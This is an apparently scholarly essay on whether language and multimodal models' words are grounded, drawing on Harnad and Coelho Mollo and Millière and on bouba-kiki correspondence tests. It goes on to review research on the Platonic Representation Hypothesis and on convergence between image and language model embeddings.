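Even if an experiment traced a model's correspondences to text or to pictures, it would not show whether the model's words are grounded, meaning connected to what they stand for by something other than more symbols. Philosophers disagree about what grounding requires, and the answer determines whether success with "bouba" and "kiki" is a sign of grounding and whether failure is a sign that grounding is missing.

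### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have meaning for the system itself, and not only for the people who read them. His example is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone trying to learn Chinese from it alone would look up one unfamiliar string of characters and find another. An adult might just manage it, as codebreakers have with ancient languages, because adults already know a language and a good deal about the world. Harnad thinks that a learner with no first language could not, and that a program that only manipulates symbols is in much the same position.

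His proposed solution starts with the senses. An "iconic representation" is an internal copy of the shape that an object, such as a horse, casts on the retina. Such copies let a person tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are. To recognise something as a horse, a person also needs a "categorical representation", which keeps only the features that distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and other things. The name "horse" attaches to this category. People can then learn more words from descriptions, so someone who recognises horses and stripes can learn "zebra" without having seen one.

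Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, calls these two routes direct and indirect grounding. He has estimated elsewhere that about 1,000 directly grounded words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary, but a text-only model has none.

Harnad's account gives a reason for caution about the bouba-kiki test. He separates relative judgments (how alike are these two things?) from absolute ones (what is this?), and naming depends on absolute judgments. Choosing the better of two shapes for "bouba" is closer to a relative judgment, so a system could do it perfectly and still be unable to recognise an object such as a balloon.

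### Three senses of grounding

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, found five meanings of "grounding" in the literature. Two of them concern shared understanding between speakers and links to a store of facts. The other three matter for correspondences:

- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects the word "balloon" with the system's own representations of how balloons look, feel or sound.
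- **Referential grounding** connects the word with actual balloons, so that it is about them.
- **Relational grounding** connects the word with other words, such as "round", "air" and "party".

Relational grounding doesn't meet the definition above, because it connects symbols only with other symbols, but researchers often use the term for it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. CLIP, for instance, connects the word "balloon" with pictures of balloons, but the model represents a picture as another list of numbers, and something still has to make those numbers refer to balloons. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. A model trained on millions of these recordings could continue any of them convincingly, and its words would have rich links to sights, sounds and movements. But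 it would have learned only to predict recordings, much as a language model learns to predict text, so those links alone would not establish whether its words referred to anything.

The disagreement with Harnad is smaller than it looks. He also says that sensory representations pick out objects through a causal connection to them and a history of interacting with them, and that a sensory copy alone doesn't mean its object, just as the image in a camera doesn't.

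A matching structure isn't enough for reference either. Suppose a system represents five items by the numbers 1 to 5. Their order fits five tones from low to high and five greys from dark to bright equally well, so it doesn't determine whether the numbers stand for tones or greys. The problem applies here because many correspondences are just such matches between two orderings. It also raises a difficulty for Anders Søgaard's suggestion that matching a language model's embeddings with those of an image model would help to connect words with objects. Eichholtz (2023) criticises this suggestion in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*.

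### Can a text-only model refer to things?

The "vector grounding problem" is Harnad's problem applied to models that compute with embeddings instead of symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière think some language models can solve it, even without images or a body. They set two conditions, taken from theories of how brain states come to represent things.

The first condition is that a state of the system carries information about something in the world. Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't represent fire, because it cannot be wrong. So evolution, learning or training must also have preserved the state because it carried that information. Some cells in the visual part of the brain respond to edges, and evolution kept them because detecting edges was useful. If such a cell responds when there is no edge, its response is an error.

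Language models can meet the information condition indirectly, because people who deal with the world wrote the text they are trained on. Most people rely on a similar indirect connection when they talk about enriched uranium, which they have never been near. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the form of language often reflects what it describes, as when a sentence lists events in the order they happened. Sound symbolism could be another example, since it lets even a word's spelling carry a little information about shape.

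For the history condition, the argument relies mainly on the later stage of training, in which developers reward a chatbot for answers people prefer, partly for their accuracy. This process preserves internal states that help the model give true answers. One weakness is that the people judging the answers can reward only what they believe to be true, so the process would also preserve a mistake they all share.

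Oddly, this account implies that a chatbot that has never processed an image could be a better candidate for reference than CLIP. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider CLIP a poor candidate because its training rewarded it only for pairing pictures with captions. Their argument is open to doubt, since keeping track of what pictures show helps a model pair new ones with captions. But in the studies of sound and shape, even a chatbot's preference for round shapes with "bouba" would probably fail the history condition. There is no fact about what shape a bouba is, so rewards for accuracy would not have selected for that preference.

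One of several objections to the account came from Jumbly Grindrod, who argued in 2024 that fine-tuning adds little to what makes language models impressive, so it would be strange if it gave them meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply in a later revision that whether a system is impressive and whether its internal states have meaning are separate questions, since quite simple organisms have meaningful internal states and a system can produce impressive output without any. This answers the objection as stated, but it makes meaning less remarkable than many readers would expect.

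Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the two conditions only redescribe it without supplying it. For Cojocariu, grounding comes from an organism's encounter with a world that matters to it. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues from ambiguity instead. "Bank" can mean the side of a river or a place for money, and the speaker's intention determines which, but the paper claims that language models lack such intentions.

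Wojciech Kryszak raised another problem in a comment on a 2026 blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière. Engineers also tune simple controllers, such as those that hold a machine at a set temperature, until their internal states guide them successfully. If such tuning is enough to give internal states meaning, the controllers' states have meaning too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this conclusion, because they don't claim that a system with meaningful states understands anything.

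None of these disputes depends on which shape a model chooses for "bouba", so drawing a conclusion about grounding from that choice requires a further argument.

### The argument from success

One such argument runs as follows:

1. People's cross-modal correspondences rest on perception.
2. Some models show the same correspondences.
3. So these models have something like perceptual grounding.

A model that shows human-like correspondences isn't necessarily grounded in perception, because two systems can reach the same answer in different ways. Text-only models show some of the same associations as people, so perception isn't the only possible source. Even in people, perceptual experience may not explain every correspondence. Chicks less than a day old match "bouba" with a round shape, so at least some of these matches may come from the way a nervous system develops rather than from what an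 animal has perceived.

Success could still be evidence of grounding without proving it. Let *a* be the probability that a grounded model passes a test and *b* the probability that an ungrounded one does. If grounding was as likely as not before the test, its probability after a pass is:

a / (a + b)

After a failure, it is:

(1 − a) / ((1 − a) + (1 − b))

The table applies these formulas to two tests, with invented values for *a* and *b*.

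| Test | *a* | *b* | Probability of grounding after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching "bouba" and "kiki" | .80 | .60 | .57 | .33 |
| Using the same acoustic cues as people | .50 | .05 | .91 | .34 |

Passing the famous test barely changes the probability that a model is grounded, because a model can easily pass by having read about the test. The test of acoustic cues is harder even for a grounded model, but passing it is much stronger evidence of grounding because few ungrounded models would pass. A test's value as evidence for grounding therefore depends mostly on whether a system could pass it without perception.

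### The argument from failure

The opposite argument starts from the negative results:

1. People match invented words with shapes because they have links between their senses.
2. CLIP does not make these matches in controlled tests.
3. So CLIP lacks such links.
4. So its words are not grounded in the way people's words are.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues write that models like CLIP do not seem to represent cross-modal associations "in a cognitively grounded manner", and that current image-text models lack flexible, intuitive mappings between the senses. They suggest this is because the models learn from which words and pictures occur together, without a body that interacts with the world, but they do not claim that the models' words refer to nothing.

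The negative results support a claim about CLIP and written pseudowords, though the test could have missed a small effect. Kouwenhoven and colleagues extend the claim to later models partly because many of them contain CLIP's image encoder, often unchanged. But they acknowledge that the layers connecting this encoder to a language model might learn a preference that the encoder lacks.

A model that lacks these matches may still have grounded words, because "bouba" has no meaning to ground. A better test of grounding is whether a model connects ordinary adjectives such as "spiky" with the things they describe, as CLIP usually did with the same drawings.

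People's answers vary too much for a failed test to show that words are ungrounded. Mandarin and Romanian speakers were not reliably better than chance in the 25-language survey, while the Swedish speakers all passed. But Mandarin and Romanian speakers presumably see and touch round objects and have ordinary words for them, so their results are not a good reason to think their words are less grounded than the Swedish speakers' words.

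Failure is strong evidence against grounding only if almost every grounded system passes. With *a* at .99 and *b* still at .60, a failure lowers the probability of grounding from .50 to about .02. With *a* at .80, the probability falls only to .33, and for some groups of listeners *a* is even lower.

Mandarin speakers show sound symbolism with other materials, so they have the general ability even if "bouba" and "kiki" don't reveal it. If success with some set of stimuli is enough for people, it has to be enough for models too, and several models pass by that standard, including text-only ones. Many people would fail a test that required success with "bouba" and "kiki" in particular.

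### A reader and a robot

Two imaginary systems help separate correspondences from grounding. The first, the Reader, has learned only from text. Its answers match people's average answers on every test of correspondences, including tests with new pseudowords. The second is a robot with cameras, microphones and touch sensors. It learned its words by handling objects in a factory, where its training strengthened whatever helped it fetch the objects people asked for. The round objects there were steel balls, which ring at a high pitch, and the spiky ones were rubber parts, which land with a dull thud. The robot therefore matches "kiki" with round shapes and "bouba" with spiky ones.

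If someone holds up a ball and asks what it is, the robot can answer, but the Reader can't take the ball as input. The robot has sensorimotor grounding and the Reader has none, yet a test of correspondences would rank the Reader above the robot. The robot's unusual answers reflect what it has perceived, because round things do sound higher in its factory.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the robot's word "ball" also refers to balls, because its training preserved states that helped it find them. Real systems are starting to resemble this robot. In their blog post, they mention Google's Gemini Robotics, which is trained on images, language and movements. But a robot that only carries out the instructions of a separate, unchanged language model would not affect what that model's words refer to.

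The Reader's words may refer to things if developers rewarded it for accuracy during training. Without such rewards, Coelho Mollo and Millière would expect reference only in limited domains. The Reader's perfect scores on correspondences are irrelevant in both cases. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model that got all its parameters by chance would lack reference, although it would answer exactly as a trained model does. On their view, no test based only on a model's answers can establish reference. Some people will see this as a reason to reject their account, but rejecting it would not make correspondences a test of reference.

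Harnad's own standard is stricter. He distinguishes a Turing test that covers only conversation from one that also requires a system to be indistinguishable from people in what it does with things. The Reader could pass at most the conversational version. The robot might fail both if an examiner asked enough questions about invented words. A single wrong answer would not identify it, since many people give the same one. Failing for this reason would show that the robot differs from people, but it would not show that the robot has lost its connection with balls.

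Some of the cues people use are in the sound and not in the spelling, but this doesn't rule out the Reader, because text can include a table of how loud a recording is at each frequency. A microphone also delivers numbers to a computer. If somebody connected the table to a live microphone and the Reader learned to use it, the Reader would have acquired a kind of hearing. Hearing in this sense depends on whether the numbers change with the sounds around the system and whether the system has learned to respond to them, not on whether they arrive as text.

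The robot's word "round" can mean the same as ours even if the robot associates it with high sounds. Egyptian participants in the 30-nation survey did not connect yellow with joy, but their word for yellow still names the same colour. The meaning would differ if the robot called every ringing object "round", whatever its shape. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that AI systems may indeed represent the world in categories unlike human ones. An examiner could check what the robot means by "round" by having it sort silent objects by shape, which would be more informative than asking it about "bouba".

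### What different results can establish

The evidence for relational grounding is already good. Text-only encoders place invented words with "sharp" letters nearer to adjectives like "spiky", so their links extend from real words to new forms. The most useful evidence is transfer to invented words that don't resemble real ones. This transfer doesn't show whether the model connects invented or real words with shapes.

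The evidence for sensorimotor grounding differs between the senses. CLIP links ordinary shape words with pictures, which is a limited form of this grounding. Results from speech models are harder to interpret, because several of the models agree with people to some extent but hardly follow spectral tilt. If altering the tilt of a recording changed a model's choice of shape in the same way as it changes people's, this would be good evidence that the model connects the sound itself with shape. The evidence would be stronger if the effect transferred to new voices and to sounds that aren't speech.

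Researchers could also intervene on a model's representations. If they found a direction in an image-text model's internal activity that separates round pictures from spiky ones, they could shift the activity for a spiky picture towards the round end. If this made the model more likely to choose "bodubo" over "kitaki", its choice would depend on how it represents shape. If nothing changed, the preference might come from some other feature of the pictures, or the researchers might have found the wrong direction. Shifting the activity by the same amount in random directions would show whether any disturbance has the same effect.

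Correspondences with pseudowords provide almost no evidence about whether a model's words refer to things, because pseudowords refer to nothing. Experiments that alter a model's representations of facts are more relevant. In one, researchers studied a model trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. Its internal activity encoded the positions of the pieces, and when the researchers changed the encoded owner of a piece, the model's predictions changed to suit the altered board. The model was evidently using a representation of the board, even though its training data contained only lists of moves.

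In a similar experiment with a chatbot, researchers could change its representation of an object's shape from round to spiky and then ask it whether the object would roll. If the answer changed, that would show that the model uses this representation to reason about objects. It would not by itself show that the representation is about objects and not just about the sentences people write about them. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, what the representation is about also depends on why training preserved it, so researchers would need to compare versions of the model from before and after the training stage that rewarded accuracy.

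## What the results show about representational convergence

Text-only models may share some of people's associations because all capable models, whatever data they learn from, come to represent the world in similar ways. Researchers call this claim representational convergence. If it is right, human-like correspondences might become more common as models grow. The evidence for convergence comes mostly from captioned pictures, and researchers disagreed for much of 2026 about how strong it is.

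### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks trained for different goals on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. Similarly, the hypothesis treats a photograph and its caption as two shadows of the same scene.

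Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so more general training narrows the range of representations that will work. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, and they expect this tendency to be stronger in larger models.

They also prove a result for an idealised world made of separate events. Some models learn by giving similar embeddings to things that occur close together. In the ideal case, the similarity of two embeddings equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the two events:

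PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

Suppose clouds appear in 20% of scenes, rain in 10%, and both together in 8%. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln(.08 / (.20 × .10)) = 1.39. If every event had exactly one picture and exactly one word, counting pictures or counting words would give the same PMI, so an image model and a language model would learn the same similarities. Real pictures and captions don't match one to one, and Huh and colleagues accept that two models can agree only as far as their data contain the same information.

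Colour is their closest example to a cross-modal correspondence. They built one map of colours from which ones occur together in photographs and another from language models' embeddings. Both maps looked roughly like the one that people's judgments produce. Marjieh and colleagues similarly recovered the colour wheel from GPT-4's similarity ratings.

### Counting shared neighbours

An image model and a language model have separate embedding spaces, so researchers cannot directly compare a picture's embedding with its caption's. Huh and colleagues instead check whether each item has the same neighbours in both spaces.

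Suppose an image model places five pictures along a line, with a balloon at 0, a beach ball at 1, a rabbit at 4, a hedgehog at 6 and a cactus at 8. A language model places their captions along another line, with the balloon at 0, the beach ball at 1, the cactus at 4, the hedgehog at 7 and the rabbit at 8. The table lists each item's two nearest neighbours.

| Item | Image model | Language model | Shared |
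|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon | beach ball, rabbit | beach ball, cactus | 1 |
| Beach ball | balloon, rabbit | balloon, cactus | 1 |
| Rabbit | hedgehog, beach ball | hedgehog, cactus | 1 |
| Hedgehog | rabbit, cactus | rabbit, cactus | 2 |
| Cactus | hedgehog, rabbit | hedgehog, beach ball | 1 |

The models share 6 of 10 neighbours, so their mutual nearest-neighbour score is .60. This is barely above the .50 expected by chance when two neighbours are picked at random from four. In the original test, which used ten neighbours and 1,024 items, chance was only about .01.

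Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures from Wikipedia and found that language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with image models. The highest score was 0.16 out of 1. They leave open whether this means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

### Do the models agree on details?

In the example, the language model's nearest neighbour for the hedgehog is the rabbit because no caption in the collection is closer. A larger collection would contain other hedgehogs. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original pictures and captions as starting points but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. They compared the language model OpenLLaMA with DINOv2, an image model trained on pictures without text. When the search covered 15 million items, the score for ten neighbours fell from .135 to .008. Pairs of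 language models and pairs of image models still scored between .35 and .62.

Koepke and colleagues use pictures of cars to explain the fall in the score. In a large collection, a picture's nearest neighbour in the image model may be another car in the same pose, while its caption's nearest neighbour in the language model is about a car of the same make. Both are good matches, but they are different items. When the number of neighbours was allowed to grow to 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable. They conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

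A score of .008 is still about 12,000 times what chance would give in a collection of that size. Koepke and colleagues correctly answer that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, but the original hypothesis is about a trend towards agreement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show mathematically that an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection, so at least part of the fall in the score comes from measuring agreement at a finer level of detail.

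Better descriptions did not raise agreement between image and language models to the level found between image models. On a standard set of labelled photographs, agreement between images and text stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. But one result fits less well with the idea that the models disagree mainly about details. For pictures within the same category, agreement between image and language models was 77% to 85% of the agreement between image models. For the averages of whole categories, the proportion was about the same, at 84% (.79 against .94).

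### Neighbours or distances?

Researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, so larger models, which have more layers, are more likely to score well by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for this by repeating the comparison with shuffled pairs. After the correction, neighbour scores still rose with model size, but measures that compare similarities across the whole collection mostly lost their upward trend.

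*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes two questions: whether agreement is local or global, and whether it concerns which items are related or how far apart they are. The paper measures global relations with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all items with the least total length. In the five-picture example, the models' trees each have four links and share three (balloon to beach ball, rabbit to hedgehog, and hedgehog to cactus). Across 204 pairs of image and language models, tree overlap generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did.

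The tree adds less evidence than it seems to. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links that models share join an item to its single nearest neighbour, as the link between balloon and beach ball does in the example. They also question whether the global trend is lost, because correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend with language-model size kept its direction, so global convergence remains an open question.

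To test agreement about distances, You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight:

weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the link's lengths in the two models, after scaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. Neighbour overlap kept 39.2% of its original value at τ = .1, but only 5.8% at τ = .01. The second test is extremely strict. If one model gives a length of .30 and the other .33, the weight is .39 at τ = .1 but less than .0001 at τ = .01. The fall to 5.8% therefore shows only that the distances are rarely almost identical in the two models. The upward trend with model size also flattened, which is more damaging to the hypothesis, although a test that counts so few links is less likely to detect a trend.

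### Better captions and the missing trend

Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the original trend of alignment rising with scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the strength of this relationship depends on the captions. They compared 21 language models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, with the models' neighbour overlap with an image model. The correlation was .46 for noisy Wikipedia captions and .66 for detailed captions written by people. It was still .59 after a language model shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so the captions' quality seems to matter more than their length.

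The two findings are compatible. Koepke and colleagues tested whether new models lie on the line fitted to old ones, while Herbst and colleagues calculated a single correlation across old and new models. If the trend levelled off, the new models would depart from the line, but the correlation across all the models could still hold.

With good captions, the overlap between image and language models exceeded .3. This was lower than the overlap between two models of the same kind, about .5, but higher than that between CLIP's image and text encoders, which learned from paired data. Most of the overlap appeared in later layers, and about 100 dimensions were enough to capture it, although the language models use 1,536 to 5,120.

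Captions also add noise, because two people describe the same scene differently. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, separates this noise from real disagreement with a formula much like the correction for unreliable human ratings:

measured agreement = underlying agreement × image reliability × text reliability

An underlying agreement of .60 would be measured as .42 if the image measurement were perfectly reliable and the text measurement had a reliability of .70. Kutlu estimated the reliabilities from several captions of each scene. On video clips, predictions from two captions came within .004 of the agreement measured by averaging 6, 12 and 18 captions.

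The correction changed the ranking of models. Before it, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters scored higher on agreement with the image model than every language model with 7 billion parameters. After it, the encoder fell behind the Pythia family of language models on the video clips. The encoder had responded more consistently to different captions of a scene, which doesn't mean it agreed more closely with the image model. So a change in raw scores with model size doesn't by itself show a change in convergence.

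### Agreement up to a rotation

Two models may arrange concepts in the same way but in different directions, like two copies of a map with one rotated. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested this by changing what models do. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then used some of the words to find the rotation that best aligns one model's directions with another's, and tested that rotation on the remaining words.

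In one experiment, researchers took the difference between a text-only model's representations of "elephant" and "dog", rotated it, and added it to an image-text model's representation of a dog photograph. The image-text model then identified an elephant. When they changed the representation of only one half of a picture of two dogs, the model identified the new object in that half alone on 92% of tests. Across most of the experiments, a rotation had 81% to 92% of the effect of the best linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space.

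The image-text model learned from pictures paired with text, so its agreement with a language model is not very surprising. Murphy and Brostow therefore also used image classifiers that had never processed text. Directions from language models had only 23% of the effect on these classifiers that the classifiers' own directions had. The figure was 20% for transfer from classifiers to language models. About two-thirds of the effect also applied to related categories. Even these classifiers depended on human input, because people chose the thousand categories they learned.

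DINOv2, which learned without category labels, showed no such agreement. But many of the neighbour studies use DINOv2 as their image model, so two models can share neighbours even when their internal directions don't have matching effects.

### Training on two views of one scene

Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove a version of the hypothesis for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. A JEPA learns to give the two inputs in a pair similar embeddings, while another part of the training stops all embeddings from becoming the same. A pair can be two descriptions of one scene, which Balestriero and LeCun call good views, or two altered copies of one description, such as the same caption with different words hidden in each, which they call bad views.

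The theorem covers models that learn separately from different kinds of data about the same finite set of world states. If the training pairs connect the same states in each kind of data, and the best solution is unique up to a rotation, the models learn the same embedding up to a rotation. This is because every picture or caption stands for one state, so embedding either one also embeds the states. The training score depends only on which states the pairs connect, so the models are solving the same problem and must reach the same solution.

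Real captions break one assumption because they rarely determine everything in a scene. The experiments still support the idea that good views matter. A text encoder with 109 million parameters, trained on descriptions of 940 million web images, reached a neighbour score of .184 with DINOv2 on the original Wikipedia test. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, reached .154. Next-word prediction on the same descriptions needed 42 times as many training samples as the JEPA to reach a score of about .11.

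This is strong evidence that the choice of training pairs can matter more than size. But it is weaker evidence about what models can learn from ordinary text, because the encoder learns from the pairs which descriptions belong to the same picture. Two of the three descriptions of each picture also came from an AI captioner that had the picture as input. Pairing alone does not explain the result, since giving a next-word predictor the same pairs in a smaller experiment with human captions raised its score only from .042 to .043.

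For sound symbolism, this route to convergence may be unhelpful. Balestriero and LeCun treat the wording of a caption as a nuisance that the encoder should ignore, because another person would describe the scene in other words. But the link between *k* and spikiness is in the wording. An encoder that gave "spiky" and "thorny" the same embedding would be ideal for matching captions with pictures, but it would discard the difference in their letters. The theorem doesn't determine what such an encoder would do with an invented word.

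### Why alignment and correspondences can come apart

All these studies compare pictures or videos with descriptions of the same scene, or words with the things they name, so the scene or thing determines which items belong together. Cross-modal correspondences, such as "bouba" with a rounded shape or a high tone with a bright patch, link features that need not belong to any common object. A high alignment score therefore does not imply human-like correspondences.

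For example, suppose an image model and a language model give every captioned picture exactly the same neighbours, so their alignment score is a perfect 1. The language model processes whole words and uses a single default embedding for any word outside its vocabulary. It therefore gives "bouba" and "kiki" the same embedding and can do no better than chance at picking which one is round. The score is still 1 because the captions contain no invented words.

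Alignment can also be perfect when a correspondence is reversed. Suppose one model orders five tones from low to high and another orders five patches from dark to bright. If researchers pair the highest tone with the darkest patch, and so on down the scale, neighbouring tones are always paired with neighbouring patches. The alignment score is therefore 1, the same as for the usual human match of high with bright. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that measures of this kind cannot establish what a representation is about.

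Conversely, a system could match sounds to shapes as people do even if its image and language models have little structure in common. For example, an image model might arrange pictures only by how curved their outlines are, and a language model might arrange text only by its proportion of "round" letters. If an engineer connects the round ends of the two scales, the combined system will match "bodubo" with a curved shape and "kitaki" with a jagged one every time. It will also place the caption "mongoose" near "balloon", though the two pictures have little in common. If the letters of ordinary captions reveal almost nothing about outlines, the two models will share neighbours at about the rate expected by chance.

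In speech models, one ability can exist without the other. The omni models rated drawn shapes almost exactly as people did, but Tsai and colleagues found that the open models failed when they had to combine hearing with vision. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that understanding cross-modal matches requires either human-like integration of the senses or awareness of common associations, but agreement about captioned pictures doesn't guarantee that a model has either one.

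### Emotions from stories and faces

Emotion could connect features that have no object in common. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image-text models represent an emotion the same way in text and in images. It covered anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The text consisted of stories from three language models, and the images came from four sets, two of real faces and two of generated pictures.

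Each emotion vector is a model's average internal activity over many examples of that emotion, minus the average for all six emotions, with directions common in neutral examples removed. Sadness, for example, has one vector from stories and another from faces. Within each of three models, the two vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only .15 to .31.

Story and face vectors can share the same arrangement even when their similarity is low. Suppose the six story vectors lie in a plane, and the six face vectors form the same pattern in that plane, rotated by 75°. The two vectors for each emotion then have a cosine similarity of about .26 (cos 75°), but a single rotation maps every story vector exactly onto the face vector for the same emotion.

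Xing and colleagues tested this by fitting a rotation to five emotions and applying it to the sixth. With one set of real faces and both sets of generated pictures, the similarity between the rotated vector and its counterpart exceeded a threshold based on shuffled data in all 27 comparisons. With the other set of real faces, RAF-DB, it did so in only four of nine. In the RAF-DB vectors, disgust lay closer to happiness and fear closer to anger, which may explain the weaker result.

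The similarities after rotation, .29 to .53 in the successful sets, are hard to interpret on their own. Subtracting the average of all six emotions makes the six differences add up to zero, so any five determine the sixth, apart from the later rescaling of their lengths. A rotation that fits five emotions well will therefore tend to fit the sixth too. Shuffled emotions have the same advantage, so scoring higher than a shuffled comparison is better evidence than the size of the similarity.

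An intervention by Xing and colleagues gives further support. When they added an emotion vector from stories to a model's representation of a face, the model became more likely to name that emotion, much as it did with a vector from images. The two kinds of vector can therefore have a similar effect even though they point in rather different directions.

These results make it more plausible that emotion links colours and textures to moods. They also show that a low similarity between a yellow patch and the word "joy" would not prove that the link is missing. The vectors' main dimension matched human ratings of valence fairly consistently across sources, while the match for arousal varied more. If the same holds for surfaces, a link between roughness and unpleasantness should be more reliable than one between roughness and agitation.

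However, the pictures showed faces and emotional scenes, which contain much more obvious signs of emotion than a plain patch or a piece of cloth. All the models had learned from images and text together, so the study does not test convergence between separately trained models. A direct test would measure the activity that yellow patches produce, subtract the average for all colours, and check whether adding the result to the model's activity as it processes a neutral sentence makes it more likely to describe joy. Researchers could then compare the results for all 12 colours with the 30-nation survey. They could do the same with photographs of textures, provided the objects in the photographs don't suggest a mood themselves.

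### Asking a text-only model to see or hear

A text-only model may contain sensory information that its usual responses don't use. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave text-only Qwen3 models a caption and asked them to imagine seeing or hearing what it described. The models wrote a continuation, usually of 128 tokens, and the researchers averaged the models' internal activity over that text. They then counted how many neighbours these averages shared with the representations of an image model and of a model trained on natural sounds.

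Asking the largest Qwen3 model to "see" raised its overlap with the image model and lowered its overlap with the sound model, and asking it to "hear" did the reverse. One caption was just the name of a dish, "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without a cue, the model wrote about where the dish came from, and the caption's neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. When asked to see the dish, the model described fried rice, omelette and toppings, and the neighbours were other foods.

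The effect depended on the text the model wrote. When the researchers took the embedding straight after the caption, adding a sensory cue lowered the overlap. Rewriting the continuation without sensory words also lowered it, as did adding ten random visual words to the captions. The cue thus worked by prompting descriptions that suited the particular scene. Larger models showed higher overlap with the matching sense.

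When Qwen3-14B answered 2,334 questions about pictures using only captions, asking it to imagine seeing the scene also raised its accuracy slightly, from 64.78% to 67.14%.

Wang and colleagues describe the resulting representations as perceptually grounded. In the terms used earlier, the evidence supports relational grounding, because the model receives no picture or sound and draws on what it learned from text about how things look and sound. The same method could reveal correspondences that a short answer misses. A model could first describe how a newly invented word would sound and then choose a shape, with a neutral description of equal length as a control. The word should be new because a long answer about "bouba" would give the model more opportunity to recall the experiment.

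### What convergence predicts as models grow

The hypothesis makes its clearest prediction about correspondences that reflect regularities in the environment. Large objects tend to make lower sounds, so models that learn from video, speech or text should all come to link large size with low pitch, and the link should strengthen as the models improve. The prediction is less clear for correspondences that come from the human nervous system or from letter shapes. A language model could learn these because people write its training text, but training on images might not produce them.

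This makes it possible to explain almost any result afterwards. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different kinds of data align, but objects that Huh and colleagues do not make clear what the models are converging on. The probabilities of events in the world are not a representation. Researchers would need to decide in advance which correspondences count as part of the shared model of reality. Illion and colleagues mention one candidate, the idea that properties such as novelty and complexity extend across the senses.

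The existing data hardly test the prediction. Larger text encoders separated round from sharp pseudowords better than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference in LLaVA or in the image generators. In most comparisons, the models differ in design or training data as well as size.

The evidence for convergence is weaker for sound, which is central to the bouba-kiki effect, than for pictures. Koepke and colleagues found that overlap with an audio model hardly changed as language models became stronger, though they suspect that short audio captions limited the scores.

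No published study seems to have measured both neighbour overlap and human-like correspondences in the same models. Researchers could start with the 21 language models that Herbst and colleagues tested, measuring each model's overlap with an image model on detailed captions and its agreement with people on several hundred pairs of new pseudowords. General ability could raise both scores and so make them correlate. If overlap correlates with ability at .66 and agreement on pseudowords does so at .60, ability alone would produce a correlation of .66 × .60 = .40 between the two scores. Only a clearly higher correlation would suggest that convergence and human-like correspondences have something more specific in common.
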